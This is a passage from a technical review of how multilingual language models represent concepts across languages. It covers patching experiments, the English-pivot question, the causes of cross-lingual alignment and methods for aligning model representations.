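This could mean that the model represents concepts and languages separately. But the model could also represent "German book" as a unit and have a separate translation route for each pair of languages. To distinguish between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated and applied it from a chosen layer upwards. With one source prompt, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", which is consistent with both explanations.

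They then replaced the single activation with the average over several source prompts for "book", with different input and output languages. Under the additive hypothesis, with a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, the average over k prompts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\bigr)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the concept part and blends only the language parts. It would not do so if each language arranged its concepts differently. In the first section's model with swapped French animals, *dog* is at (1, 0, 0) and *chien* at (0, 1, 1), so their average is (½, ½, ½). *Cat* and *chat* have the same average, so the later layers could not distinguish the two animals. Without the swap, the averages are (1, 0, ½) and (0, 1, ½), which are easy to distinguish. Patching in the average therefore tests whether the languages have aligned points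 and whether the model can use them.

Patching in the average across languages raised the probability of "book" in Chinese above its level with the single patch. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not raise it, so the gain came from combining languages. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

A model with separate concepts for each language might still use the German part of such an average, because a vector with thousands of dimensions can hold several unrelated components. But each component would be weaker than in a single patch, so one would expect the probability to fall. A more practical problem is that Chinese was one of the input languages, so the average included an activation computed from the Chinese word that the model had to produce.

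The result also doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model turned each language's word for "book" into the same English form, the average would work just as well.

### When the shared space forms

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average, which left 42 pairs of source languages for translation from French into English. When the output was Chinese, however, the average still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Chinese. They used 256 pairs of concepts and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, because *organ* and *organizer* can start with the same token.

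For most language pairs, the model expressed the patched concept correctly at least as often as it did when translating the word normally, even at early checkpoints. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concept spaces form early and improve gradually. The gains from patching were largest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, which roughly follows the amount of training text in each language.

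They also patched in activations from a prompt in which the model only had to copy an English word. With English output, this initially worked slightly better than patching in the multilingual average. With Russian or Chinese output, it worked no better and sometimes worse. If the model pivoted through English, English activations should be the best starting point for every output language. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the English patch comes from one prompt, while the multilingual patch averages over dozens, which cancels out more noise.

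Individual answers show that some of the gains came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. The French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model normally translated it as *avocado*, but with the patch it answered *attorney*, which the dataset counts as correct. For *tour*, it normally copied the French word, but with the patch it answered *tower*. For the Spanish *mañana*, the answer changed from *morning* to *tomorrow*, although both are correct translations. Averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists in only one of them, so the patch specifies more clearly which meaning to express. This could also explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found. The effect still requires the languages to share a representation, because otherwise words from other languages could not help settle what *avocat* means.

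EuroLLM's translations improved again in the last tenth of training, especially for languages with less text. Körner and colleagues attribute this to translations in the training data that link many languages directly instead of through English. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the checkpoints can't show which change was responsible.

### Shared features with English as the default

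In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder's features predict the outputs of the feed-forward steps in the same layer and later ones, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

The researchers labelled parts of the circuit multilingual. Of the 27 features in those parts, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuit for every language. The researchers then changed one part of the task at a time. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" in the same way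 gave the opposite of "hot", and replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed six times the normal activation, which suggests that the features capture only part of what the model uses.

The multilingual features for "large" still favored English, often having a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese one. Other languages therefore depended more on extra language-specific features that promote their words. Anthropic describes this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. This resembles the example of *flower* and 花, where the later layers have to add the Chinese part for 花 but nothing extra for *flower*.

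The amount of sharing also depends on how much context the model has. Preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) showed that matching English and French paragraphs shared more active features in their last sentences than in their first. For unrelated paragraphs, the overlap fell, so the rise isn't due to features that are active on any long text. Tests on single words may therefore underestimate how many features two languages share in ordinary use.

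### Training without English

If the shared space exists only because English dominates training, it should disappear when English is removed from the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90% to 20%. They trained another model on equal amounts of the four languages other than English. They then measured how evenly each transcoder feature was active across languages, using the same kind of entropy score that Andrylie and colleagues used to find language-specific features.

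In every 12-layer model, features in the middle layers were more multilingual than those at either end. In the model trained without English, they were most multilingual in layers 5 and 6. Models can therefore develop shared features in their middle layers without English, which is good evidence against the strictest version of the English-pivot hypothesis. Another language could have served as the pivot in that model, but its four languages had equal amounts of training text, so none was an obvious candidate.

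English does seem to affect the shared space. As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and the English ones rose from 77% to 84%. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a "pivot language", which is confusing because the space can form without a dominant language. They also call its emergence a property of the architecture, but that claim is too strong because their four-layer models did not show the pattern.

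### Languages outside the core

Most of these studies use a few languages with plenty of text. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 languages in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) on translated sentences. Correlations were strong between languages with plenty of text and weaker when either language had little. The models also represented languages from the same family or region more similarly. Wilie and colleagues conclude that the models have a core region where many languages overlap, plus fragments only loosely connected to it.

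They also propose a score for how well a language ℓ mixes with the others:

$$\mathrm{ILO}_\ell=\frac{2\,B_\ell R_\ell}{B_\ell+R_\ell}$$

B_ℓ is the share of the language's sentences whose nearest neighbours include sentences from at least a set number of other languages. R_ℓ is the share of other languages that appear as a neighbour of any of its sentences. A neighbour doesn't have to be a translation, so the score measures whether languages occupy the same region rather than whether corresponding points align. R_ℓ is also easy to raise, because Thai counts as reached if just one sentence has a Thai neighbour.

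The neuron correlations avoid this problem because they compare each sentence with its own translation. They support partial overlap, at least for languages with little text, but they don't establish a sharp boundary between a core and separate fragments. The languages could just as well form a continuum. The conclusions from patching are also limited, because Körner and colleagues averaged only over languages EuroLLM was trained on, plus Cantonese, and the model largely failed to translate Swahili and Welsh even without a patch.

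### Different probes, different languages

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) suggests that the probing method accounts for much of the apparent English. It compares three methods on the same vectors. The first is the logit lens, and the second is the tuned lens, which learns a map from each layer to the final one before decoding. The third fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's activations at a layer and computes which language's distribution a new vector most likely came from, without using the output vectors.

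On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens found much more English than the other two methods. In Llama 3.1, it still showed a strong English signal between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers, where the Gaussian method already favoured the task languages. In Apertus, a more multilingual model, neither the logit lens nor the Gaussian method found much English in the later layers. Agreement between the two methods on the dominant language was low throughout training in both models that Bayazit and colleagues followed.

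However, the other two methods may also be biased. Training the tuned lens to predict the final output could hide a detour through English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The Gaussian method learns from activations labelled with the input language, so it may favour that language. It still found a temporary shift towards English in Aya-23, which makes it harder to dismiss all the English as an artifact of the output vectors. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method best reflects what the model does.

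The language of a lens's output can depend on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested lenses on Qwen3.5-9B with a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. A lens fitted on English text decoded a vector as *London*, while one fitted on Chinese text decoded the same vector as 伦敦. English words decoded from a Chinese prompt can therefore come from the text used to fit the lens, though Gurnee and colleagues had interpreted them as evidence of computation in English.

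The default also isn't always English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onwards in a model trained to reason in Japanese, and many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found evidence of an early default to English and other well-resourced Latin-script languages using both the logit lens and activation patching, which is more convincing than a lens result alone. When the model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens gave Latin-script tokens a probability of 0.94 by layer 19, and English function words peaked at 0.47 in layer 22. For Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens began to rise only at layer 24. But English was the source language in these examples, so some of the English signal could come from the text being translated.

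Researchers could test this more directly by removing the directions that distinguish English from other languages in a model's middle layers while it translates from French into Chinese. If the model uses English as a pivot, its translations should get much worse, and more so than after removing the corresponding directions for German. If the space is neutral and only decodes as English, the lens should show fewer English words, but the Chinese translations should stay mostly intact.

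## Why do languages align without translated training data?

Google trained mBERT without translations, yet the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly. Researchers have proposed at least five causes: tokens shared between languages, weights shared by all languages, too little capacity to store each language separately, similarities in the languages' structure, and translations hidden in text that looks monolingual. To test a cause, they train a new model without it and check whether the languages still align.

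### Shared tokens

Words such as "Paris" and "DNA" appear in many Wikipedias with the same meaning, so they might help align the languages. To remove this overlap, K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created Fake-English by shifting the Unicode number of every character in the English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake-English has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language.

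They then trained BERT models on pairs of languages. After fine-tuning on English XNLI, a model trained on English and Spanish got 72.3% right in Spanish. With Fake-English in place of English, accuracy was 70.9%. For Russian and Hindi, accuracy fell by less than one point.

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) got a similar result by adding a language prefix to every word, which lowered scores by about one point on XNLI and on parsing. Extra links between distant languages did help. Replacing some training words with dictionary translations raised accuracy on Chinese XNLI from 68.3% to 72.1%.

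The two languages in these models were still linked in other ways. Both used the same marker for a hidden word, and training sometimes replaced a word with a random one, which could come from the other language. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, removed such links one by one. They trained tiny BERT models, each in under 40 minutes, on a simplified English New Testament and a Fake-English copy made by adding 2,048 to every token's number. They scored each model by the share of words and sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other language was the correct counterpart, averaged over the input layer and layer 8.

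| Change to the model or its training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random replacement words | 0.68 |
| Separate special markers for each language | 0.66 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| All three of these changes | 0.12 |
| Larger model | 0.58 |
| Larger model with separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Different halves of the text for each language | 0.25 |
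| Fake-English sentences in reverse order | 0.01 |

The markers and random words made little difference on their own. The position vectors, which encode each token's place in the sentence, mattered far more. But Fake-English is a word-for-word copy of English, so each word occurs at the same positions in both languages. Real translations reorder, add and drop words, so position is probably a weaker clue between real languages.

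### Shared weights and limited capacity

Wu and colleagues also gave each language its own copy of some lower layers in eight-layer models. With separate token vectors and a separate first three layers, XNLI accuracy was 69.2% in French and 56.4% in Chinese, compared with 73.6% and 68.3% when the languages shared everything. With six separate layers, accuracy fell to 51.6% in French and 34.4% in Chinese, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Sharing the top five layers was therefore enough for a good deal of transfer, but sharing only the top two was not enough.

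Models trained separately on two languages already arrange sentences in similar ways, which makes this alignment less surprising. Sharing weights may mainly have to remove the rotation between the two arrangements. Wu and colleagues suggest that this saves capacity because the same weights can then serve both languages.

If they are right, a model with spare capacity should align its languages less. Dufter and Schütze found some support for this. Making the vectors twelve times as long lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.58, or from 0.30 to 0.01 if each language had its own position vectors. However, the first drop came entirely from word translation, while sentence retrieval stayed the same or improved. The larger model also fitted its small training text almost perfectly, so it may have memorised much of it.

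The experiments so far don't establish that a model must be short of capacity for its languages to align. K and colleagues found that deeper models and models with more parameters transferred better, probably because they were also better at the task in the first language. The encoder that Del and Fishel studied, with 10.7 billion parameters, still showed the usual rise in similarity between languages in its middle layers. But such a model also has far more text to learn, so its size alone doesn't rule out a shortage of capacity.

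### Similar structure

English and Fake-English have identical structure, which K and colleagues define as every property of a language that doesn't depend on its script. To test which properties matter, they shuffled the words within sentences in both languages during pretraining. With the heaviest shuffling, XNLI accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. Scores for finding names fell much more, from 62.9 to 2.9 in Hindi. Some of the decline may be unrelated to alignment, since a model trained only on shuffled text is probably worse at any single language too.

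They also replaced the second language's sentences with random words drawn at their normal frequencies. XNLI accuracy was then 34 to 36%, so word frequencies alone contribute almost nothing. The useful information seems to lie in which words occur together, and partly in their order.

Dufter and Schütze's result for reversed Fake-English is harder to explain. Reversing a sentence keeps the same words next to each other, so anyone who noticed the reversal could still match every word with its original. Yet the score fell to 0.01, although the model predicted hidden words about as well as before. Apparently, the same weights must be able to process both languages, even when the text contains the information needed to match them. Weights suited to an article before its noun are of little use when the article comes after it.

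### How many dictionaries fit the data?

Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic models aligned corresponding numbers across two languages only when the models learned to pick the larger of two numbers as well as to add. To explain this, the researchers counted the ways of matching the two languages' numbers that fit the training data.

Suppose we relabel one language's numbers, using σ for the numbers that go into a sum and τ for the answers. (The two can differ because the models have separate parameters for input and output numbers.) All the sums stay correct if

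$$\tau(a+b)=\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)\quad\text{for all }a,b$$

Setting b = 0 gives τ(a) = σ(a) + σ(0). Substituting this into the equation gives σ(a + b) + σ(0) = σ(a) + σ(b). If s(x) stands for σ(x) − σ(0), this says that s(a + b) = s(a) + s(b). Every number is a sum of ones, so s(x) must be x times s(1). Writing k for s(1) and δ for σ(0), we get

$$\sigma(x)=kx+\delta,\qquad \tau(x)=kx+2\delta$$

With k = 5 and δ = 1, for example, the sum 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 11 + 16 = 27, which is also correct. There are 112 possible values of k, since k can't be 0, and 113 possible values of δ, which gives 12,656 relabellings. For every answer, some of these relabellings change it.

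In subtraction, δ cancels, because (ka + δ) − (kb + δ) = k(a − b). There are still 12,656 relabellings, but the answer 0 stays 0 in all of them. When the task is to find the larger of two numbers, setting a = b shows that σ and τ must be the same. The relabelling must also keep the numbers in order, so it must leave every number from 0 to 112 unchanged.

| Training | Relabellings | Answers that never move | Cosine for 0 | Cosine for other answers |
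|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | None | 0.051 | 0.015 |
| Addition as two separate tasks | 12,656 | None | −0.083 | 0.003 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | 0.907 | −0.016 |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.792 | 0.032 |
| Addition and maximum | 1 | All | 0.875 | 0.843 |

The pattern varies with the answers that stay the same under every relabelling, not with the number of relabellings. Teaching addition a second time, as a separate task, changed nothing, so the effect of the maximum task doesn't come from having a second task.

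In a further experiment, Riemenschneider and Frank changed the model instead of the data. They made each language use the same vectors for its input and output numbers, which forces σ and τ to be the same. Then δ must equal 2δ, so δ is 0 and the answer 0 can no longer move. In models trained only on addition, they tested whether sums equal to 0 in one language most often decoded as 0 in the other. This happened in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 1 of 40 in the original design. The theory predicted this result, and because the training data was unchanged, it is hard to attribute the result to some other property of the tasks.

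However, the counting only determines which matches are consistent with the data. Training never compares the two languages, so a model could learn the maximum task with two unrelated sets of vectors. Presumably it is easier to use the same weights for both languages, which requires the numbers from each language to be in the order those weights use. If so, shared weights encourage the model to use the same computation for both languages, and the tasks determine whether doing so also fixes the place of each number. This would also fit the failure on reversed English, where the words could be matched but the same computation didn't work for both word orders.

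The numbers may also align less precisely than the high cosines suggest. If the maximum task makes the model arrange numbers roughly by size, 50 in one language would lie close to 50 in the other, but also to 49 and 51. This would help explain why the exact answer was readable across languages only 12.5% of the time. Comparing the cosines of neighbouring numbers would test this.

In real text, many relations can serve the same purpose as the maximum task. In the first section's example, *chien* and *chat* could trade places without affecting the French subspace. But texts in both languages describe dogs barking and cats purring, which rules out the swap if the words for barking and purring are themselves aligned. Riemenschneider and Frank expect rare words and languages with little text to align less reliably, because the training data contains fewer of these relations for them.

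### Translations hidden in ordinary text

Real training data also contain more direct clues, such as bilingual websites, dictionaries and articles that quote foreign terms. Researchers have tested how much these clues matter by adding translations and by removing mixed-language text.

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) compares four decoders with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of about 80% English and 20% Finnish. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the text. In all four models, PWCCA between translated sentences peaked near 0.7, well above the scores for shuffled pairs and for an untrained model. The model trained without paired translations had 4,666 neurons that responded selectively to Finnish, slightly more than the roughly 4,500 in the others. But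 there was only one model for each amount, so the difference could be chance.

The model with 0% may still have seen translations. To keep the topics similar, Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of every model's text from the translation datasets, so this model may have seen many of the same sentences in both languages, but not side by side. They also mention that their filters may have missed translations in the web text. Their experiment is therefore a better test of whether pairing the sentences helps than of whether having the same content in both languages helps. In Dufter and Schütze's tiny models, giving each language a different half of the New Testament cut the score from 0.70 to 0.25, but this also halved the amount of text in each language.

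In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained decoders with 1.35 billion parameters on English plus German, Spanish or French, using 60 billion tokens of each language. Removing every document that contained both languages, about 2% of the text, lowered average translation quality from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents that contained translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those that mixed languages without translating (code-switching) raised it to 12.4.

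The last figure is an average over languages with very different results. Based on the scores for each direction, code-switched documents recovered about half of the loss for Spanish, a third for French and none for German. (These scores average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, not the published 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4.) So it is too strong to conclude that code-switching contributes little to translation in general.

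Part of the drop came from answering in the wrong language. Without bilingual documents, only 44% of translations into German were in German, down from 87%. The German ones were also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU, down from 17.4. They often kept the gist but lost details, such as by translating "kids" as the German word for "family".

Without the bilingual documents, sentences stayed well aligned but words became less aligned. In layer 12, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% with them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%.

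Scores on most other tasks hardly changed. On one test of answering questions across languages, the score fell from 30.4 to 27.5, while on another it rose from 21.7 to 23.2. Scores for reasoning and paraphrase detection were about the same with and without the bilingual documents. But many of these scores were close to chance, such as about 52% for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, so they had little room to fall. The tasks also seem to stay within one language, so they may not require much alignment.

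### When mixed text makes a large difference

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, found a much larger effect on alignment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. When they replaced all documents containing both languages with others from the same sources, the model's MEXA alignment score fell from 0.66 to 0.43. When they replaced the same number of single-language documents as a control, the score stayed at 0.66.

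The replacement changed much of the Chinese data, because about half of the Chinese documents contained some English. Many of these documents use English names and technical terms, so removing them probably changed the topics too, and the control doesn't rule this out. Of the kinds of mixing they tested, adding a sentence's translation in brackets improved the model's Chinese least. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' results, since text can help a model translate without making it much better at predicting Chinese.

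The effect can be large even in smaller models. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained decoders with 98 million parameters on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. For some of these decoders, a language model had rewritten two-thirds of the training text, translating some of the words or sentences into another language. Retrieval of the correct translation rose from 5.5% to 61.4% between English and Chinese, but only from 79.0% to 87.5% between English and Dutch.

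In control experiments, inserting random foreign words slightly lowered English–Chinese retrieval, to 4.2%, so the inserted words must fit the context to help. Adding a full translation after a document raised retrieval to only 25.3%. Words not involved in the rewriting also moved closer to their translations, by about 70% as much as the inserted words. Even without mixed text, the correct translation typically ranked about 105th out of 997, compared with 499th by chance. The languages were therefore already roughly aligned, and mixing made the alignment more precise.

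But the quality of the mixing seems to matter. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, replaced about 10% of words using a dictionary extracted from subtitles. English–Dutch retrieval rose from about 14% to as much as 31%, while English–Chinese retrieval fell from about 6% to 3%. In the Chinese models, translations of single words became more similar, but so did unrelated words, so the higher similarity did not help retrieval. Huang and colleagues think their dictionary was noisy, and its errors may resemble the random insertions that also failed in Rooryck and colleagues' experiment. They also seem to have compared the vectors that enter the first layer, where Rooryck and colleagues found that mixing had little effect.

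The table compares models trained without and with translations or mixed text.

| Study | Language paired with English | Text in that language | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and Tiedemann | Finnish | 40 billion tokens | PWCCA | About 0.7 | About 0.7 |
| Shao and colleagues | German, Spanish or French | 60 billion tokens | Sentence retrieval | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Shao and colleagues | German, Spanish or French | 60 billion tokens | Word retrieval | 55.1% | 68.7% |
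| Wang and colleagues | Chinese | 0.6 billion tokens | MEXA | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Rooryck and colleagues | Chinese | About 33 million words | Sentence retrieval | 5.5% | 61.4% |
| Rooryck and colleagues | Dutch | About 33 million words | Sentence retrieval | 79.0% | 87.5% |

Differences in the amount of text and the choice of languages could explain most of the disagreement. With tens of billions of tokens, ordinary text alone may contain enough relations to align sentences. With less text, direct clues matter more, unless the languages are as close as English and Dutch, which also share an alphabet and many words.

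Differences between the measures explain some of the remaining disagreement. At the layer where Rooryck and colleagues' mixed-text model did best, English–Chinese retrieval was 68%, compared with 7% without mixed text, but CKA was only slightly higher (0.63 compared with 0.56). A similarity score for the whole arrangement can therefore change little even when the nearest sentences change a lot, and this may have happened with PWCCA in the English–Finnish models. But it can't explain why Shao and colleagues' sentence retrieval hardly changed.

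None of these studies varied only the amount of text. Testing the removal of bilingual documents at 0.6, 6 and 60 billion training tokens, for both German and Chinese, would separate the effect of scale from the effect of language.

### When alignment appears

Alignment starts early in training. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, PWCCA had begun to rise in the middle layers by step 5,000 of 95,367, after about 10 billion tokens. This fits Körner and colleagues' finding that shared concepts form early. Paired translations may have sped up alignment. When the researchers steered the models from English into Finnish, the model trained on the most translations stayed closest to the English context during the first 20,000 training steps, but this advantage later shrank.

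Other kinds of sharing take longer to develop. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* follows BLOOM-560M through its training. At step 1,000, a probe could identify a text's language well from every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and also dipped in the middle layers before recovering towards the output. Meanwhile, the neurons that best detected a concept such as "house" became more similar across languages. Late in training, activating neurons chosen using Spanish text made the model write about the concept in English.

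Riemenschneider and Frank interpret their result as compression, in which the model first stores each language separately and then merges them because its capacity is limited. The timing fits this explanation, but they found the same pattern in BLOOM-7B1, which has about twelve times as many parameters. If limited capacity were the cause, the larger model should merge its languages later or less, but testing that would require models that differ only in size.

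Alignment may not improve steadily during training either. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, compared the 50 neurons that best encoded grammatical features in different languages, using checkpoints of three BLOOM models. Overlap between languages collapsed at step 600,000 in the smallest model and at step 400,000 in the middle-sized one, where it later recovered. It improved throughout only in the largest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and four usable checkpoints.

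The models also became worse at English at the same checkpoints, so these collapses probably don't mean that the languages drifted apart. Unstable training or a damaged checkpoint could cause both problems. The collapses also make the reported link between overlap and transfer harder to interpret. Across checkpoints, average overlap correlated with average XNLI transfer at about 0.8 in the two smaller models, but a single checkpoint where everything fails can produce much of a correlation like this. In the largest model, which had no collapse, the correlation was 0.40 and not significant.

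Once languages have aligned, they seem to stay aligned without further mixed-language text. Rooryck and colleagues trained some models first on text that mixed words from different languages, then on text that mixed sentences from different languages, and finally on monolingual documents only. Retrieval improved during the first two stages and held steady through the third.

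## Does forcing languages into alignment improve transfer?

Kargaran and colleagues found that alignment correlates with task performance, but this doesn't show that better alignment improves performance. A more direct test is to align an existing model's languages more closely and check whether a task learned in English transfers better to the others.

### Ways to align a model

Most methods need translated sentences and a word aligner, a program that predicts which words translate each other. The least disruptive method uses a Procrustes rotation to match one language's contextual vectors to another's, which preserves the information in them. But *Cross-lingual Alignment vs Joint Training* (2019) points out that this works only for fixed representations. Fine-tuning would change the vectors the rotation was fitted to.

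Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, instead retrained all of mBERT so that translated words get similar vectors. For a sentence s in another language, such as Greek, and its English translation t, they minimised

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert f(s_i)-f(t_j)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\lVert f(t_j)-f_0(t_j)\rVert^2$$

f(s_i) is the model's vector for the i-th Greek word. The first sum covers the word pairs that the aligner matched. On its own, this sum would be zero if the model gave every word the same vector. The second sum, weighted by λ = 1, prevents this by penalising any English word's vector for moving away from f₀(t_j), its value in the original model. The English vectors therefore stay roughly in place while the Greek ones move towards them.

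The penalty preserves only what the model encodes about English. If the first sum reached zero, Spanish *luna* would have the same vector as English *moon*, and nothing in English requires that vector to encode that *luna* is feminine.

A contrastive loss is less strict than a squared-distance loss, because it only requires a word to be closer to its translation than to other words. In Wu's example, the squared-distance loss pulls English *ate* and Spanish *comió* as close together as possible, while the contrastive loss pulls them closer and pushes other words away. In *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) tried two versions of the contrastive loss, which correspond to weak and strong alignment. The weak version pushes away only words from the other language, and the strong version also pushes away words from the same language.

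In *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Zhao, Eger and colleagues (2020) tested a method that needs no translations. They normalised the vectors by subtracting the mean from each coordinate and dividing by the standard deviation. Unlike centring alone, this can also remove differences in scale between languages.

### Which early gains survived?

Cao and colleagues aligned mBERT on 250,000 translated sentences per language, fine-tuned it on English XNLI and tested it on five other languages. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points in Bulgarian, 4.4 in Greek, 2.7 in German, 1.1 in French and 1.0 in Spanish. In Bulgarian and Greek, the model did about as well as one trained on machine translations of the English training data. Rotating the word vectors instead gave no gain on average.

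They also measured how often a word's nearest neighbour was its translation in the matching sentence. This rose from 24% to 50% on average, and the languages where it rose most also tended to gain most on XNLI. That fits the idea that alignment caused the gains. But there are only five languages, and those that started lowest had the most room to improve on both measures.

Wu and Dredze repeated the test with up to a million sentence pairs per language, four tasks and five random seeds. They also used XLM-R, which is trained on much more text than mBERT. The table shows averages over nine languages, including English.

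| Model and alignment method | XNLI | Finding names | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, none | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, rotation | 70.0 | 63.7 | 79.5 | 53.6 |
| mBERT, squared distance | 69.7 | 67.1 | 78.0 | 52.2 |
| mBERT, strong contrastive | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 | 53.0 |
| XLM-R base, none | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| XLM-R base, rotation | 73.4 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 55.6 |
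| XLM-R base, squared distance | 75.7 | 65.7 | 81.3 | 56.2 |
| XLM-R base, strong contrastive | 76.0 | 66.1 | 81.4 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large, none | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

The standard deviation across runs of the unaligned mBERT was 0.8 points on XNLI and about half a point on tagging and parsing. Only mBERT's gains in tagging and parsing stand out from this noise, and they are at most about one point. No alignment method clearly improved XLM-R, and using its larger version helped far more than any alignment.

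Even the gains from rotation are uncertain. Wu and Dredze froze the encoder and trained four extra layers on top when they tested rotation, but fine-tuned the whole encoder for the other methods. That difference could explain both rotation's better tagging and its much worse scores for finding names.

Repeated runs are especially important for zero-shot transfer. In his dissertation, Wu blended the weights of a model fine-tuned on English with those of a model fine-tuned on English and a second language. Accuracy in English stayed high for every blend, while accuracy in the second language rose steadily as the blend moved closer to the bilingual model. Many models are therefore about equally good in English but differ in how well they transfer, and English training data can't determine which of these models a run produces.

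The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and Dredze did not test Bulgarian or Greek. In a smaller experiment by Cao and colleagues, with 20,000 sentences per language, gains averaged 0.8 points across the five non-English languages that both studies cover. A gain of that size would be hard to detect among Wu and Dredze's runs.

### Tasks and languages that gain most

Zhao and colleagues applied Cao and colleagues' method to 19 languages, including Tagalog, Javanese and Marathi. Accuracy on XNLI rose by 5.2 points for mBERT but fell by 0.2 for XLM-R. Normalisation was more consistent, raising accuracy by 1.9 points for mBERT and 2.5 for XLM-R. With both methods combined, mBERT gained most in languages with small Wikipedias and in those least similar to English.

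On a second task, judging translations by comparing their word vectors with those of the source sentence, normalisation improved XLM-R's correlation with human ratings by 27 points. Before normalisation, even random word pairs had a cosine close to 1 in XLM-R's last layer, so almost any method that spreads the vectors out should help. In one analysis, all the paper's methods combined gained almost 30 points at the last layer but less than 15 at the layer before it.

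It is also unclear whether normalisation works by removing language differences. Zhao and colleagues estimated each language's mean from batches of only eight examples, and the gains on XNLI shrank as they made the batches larger. If the gains came only from removing each language's mean, larger batches should not reduce them, because they give a better estimate of that mean.

Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) compared the broadest range of tasks in *AlignFreeze*. They applied a contrastive loss to DistilMBERT (a smaller version of mBERT), mBERT and XLM-R base, with five runs each. They also tried freezing the lower half of the layers during alignment. The table counts combinations of model and language whose score changed by more than one standard deviation.

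| Task | Combinations | All layers aligned: better / worse | Lower half frozen: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 102 | 74 / 2 | 84 / 0 |
| Finding names | 102 | 33 / 30 | 31 / 13 |
| XNLI | 36 | 13 / 11 | 18 / 7 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 33 | 5 / 23 | 2 / 23 |

(The counts are sums of the results for each model. The published total for question answering is lower and doesn't match them.)

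Alignment reliably improved only part-of-speech tagging, by 3.8 points for DistilMBERT, 2.6 for mBERT and 0.4 for XLM-R. On XNLI, it helped eight of twelve languages in mBERT but harmed eight of twelve in XLM-R. It worsened question answering in every language for mBERT and in all but one for XLM-R.

Bakos and colleagues conclude that alignment does the most harm in the lower layers. Freezing those layers prevented the losses in tagging, including a two-point loss for Persian in XLM-R, but did not help with question answering.

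### Aligning the middle layers of decoders

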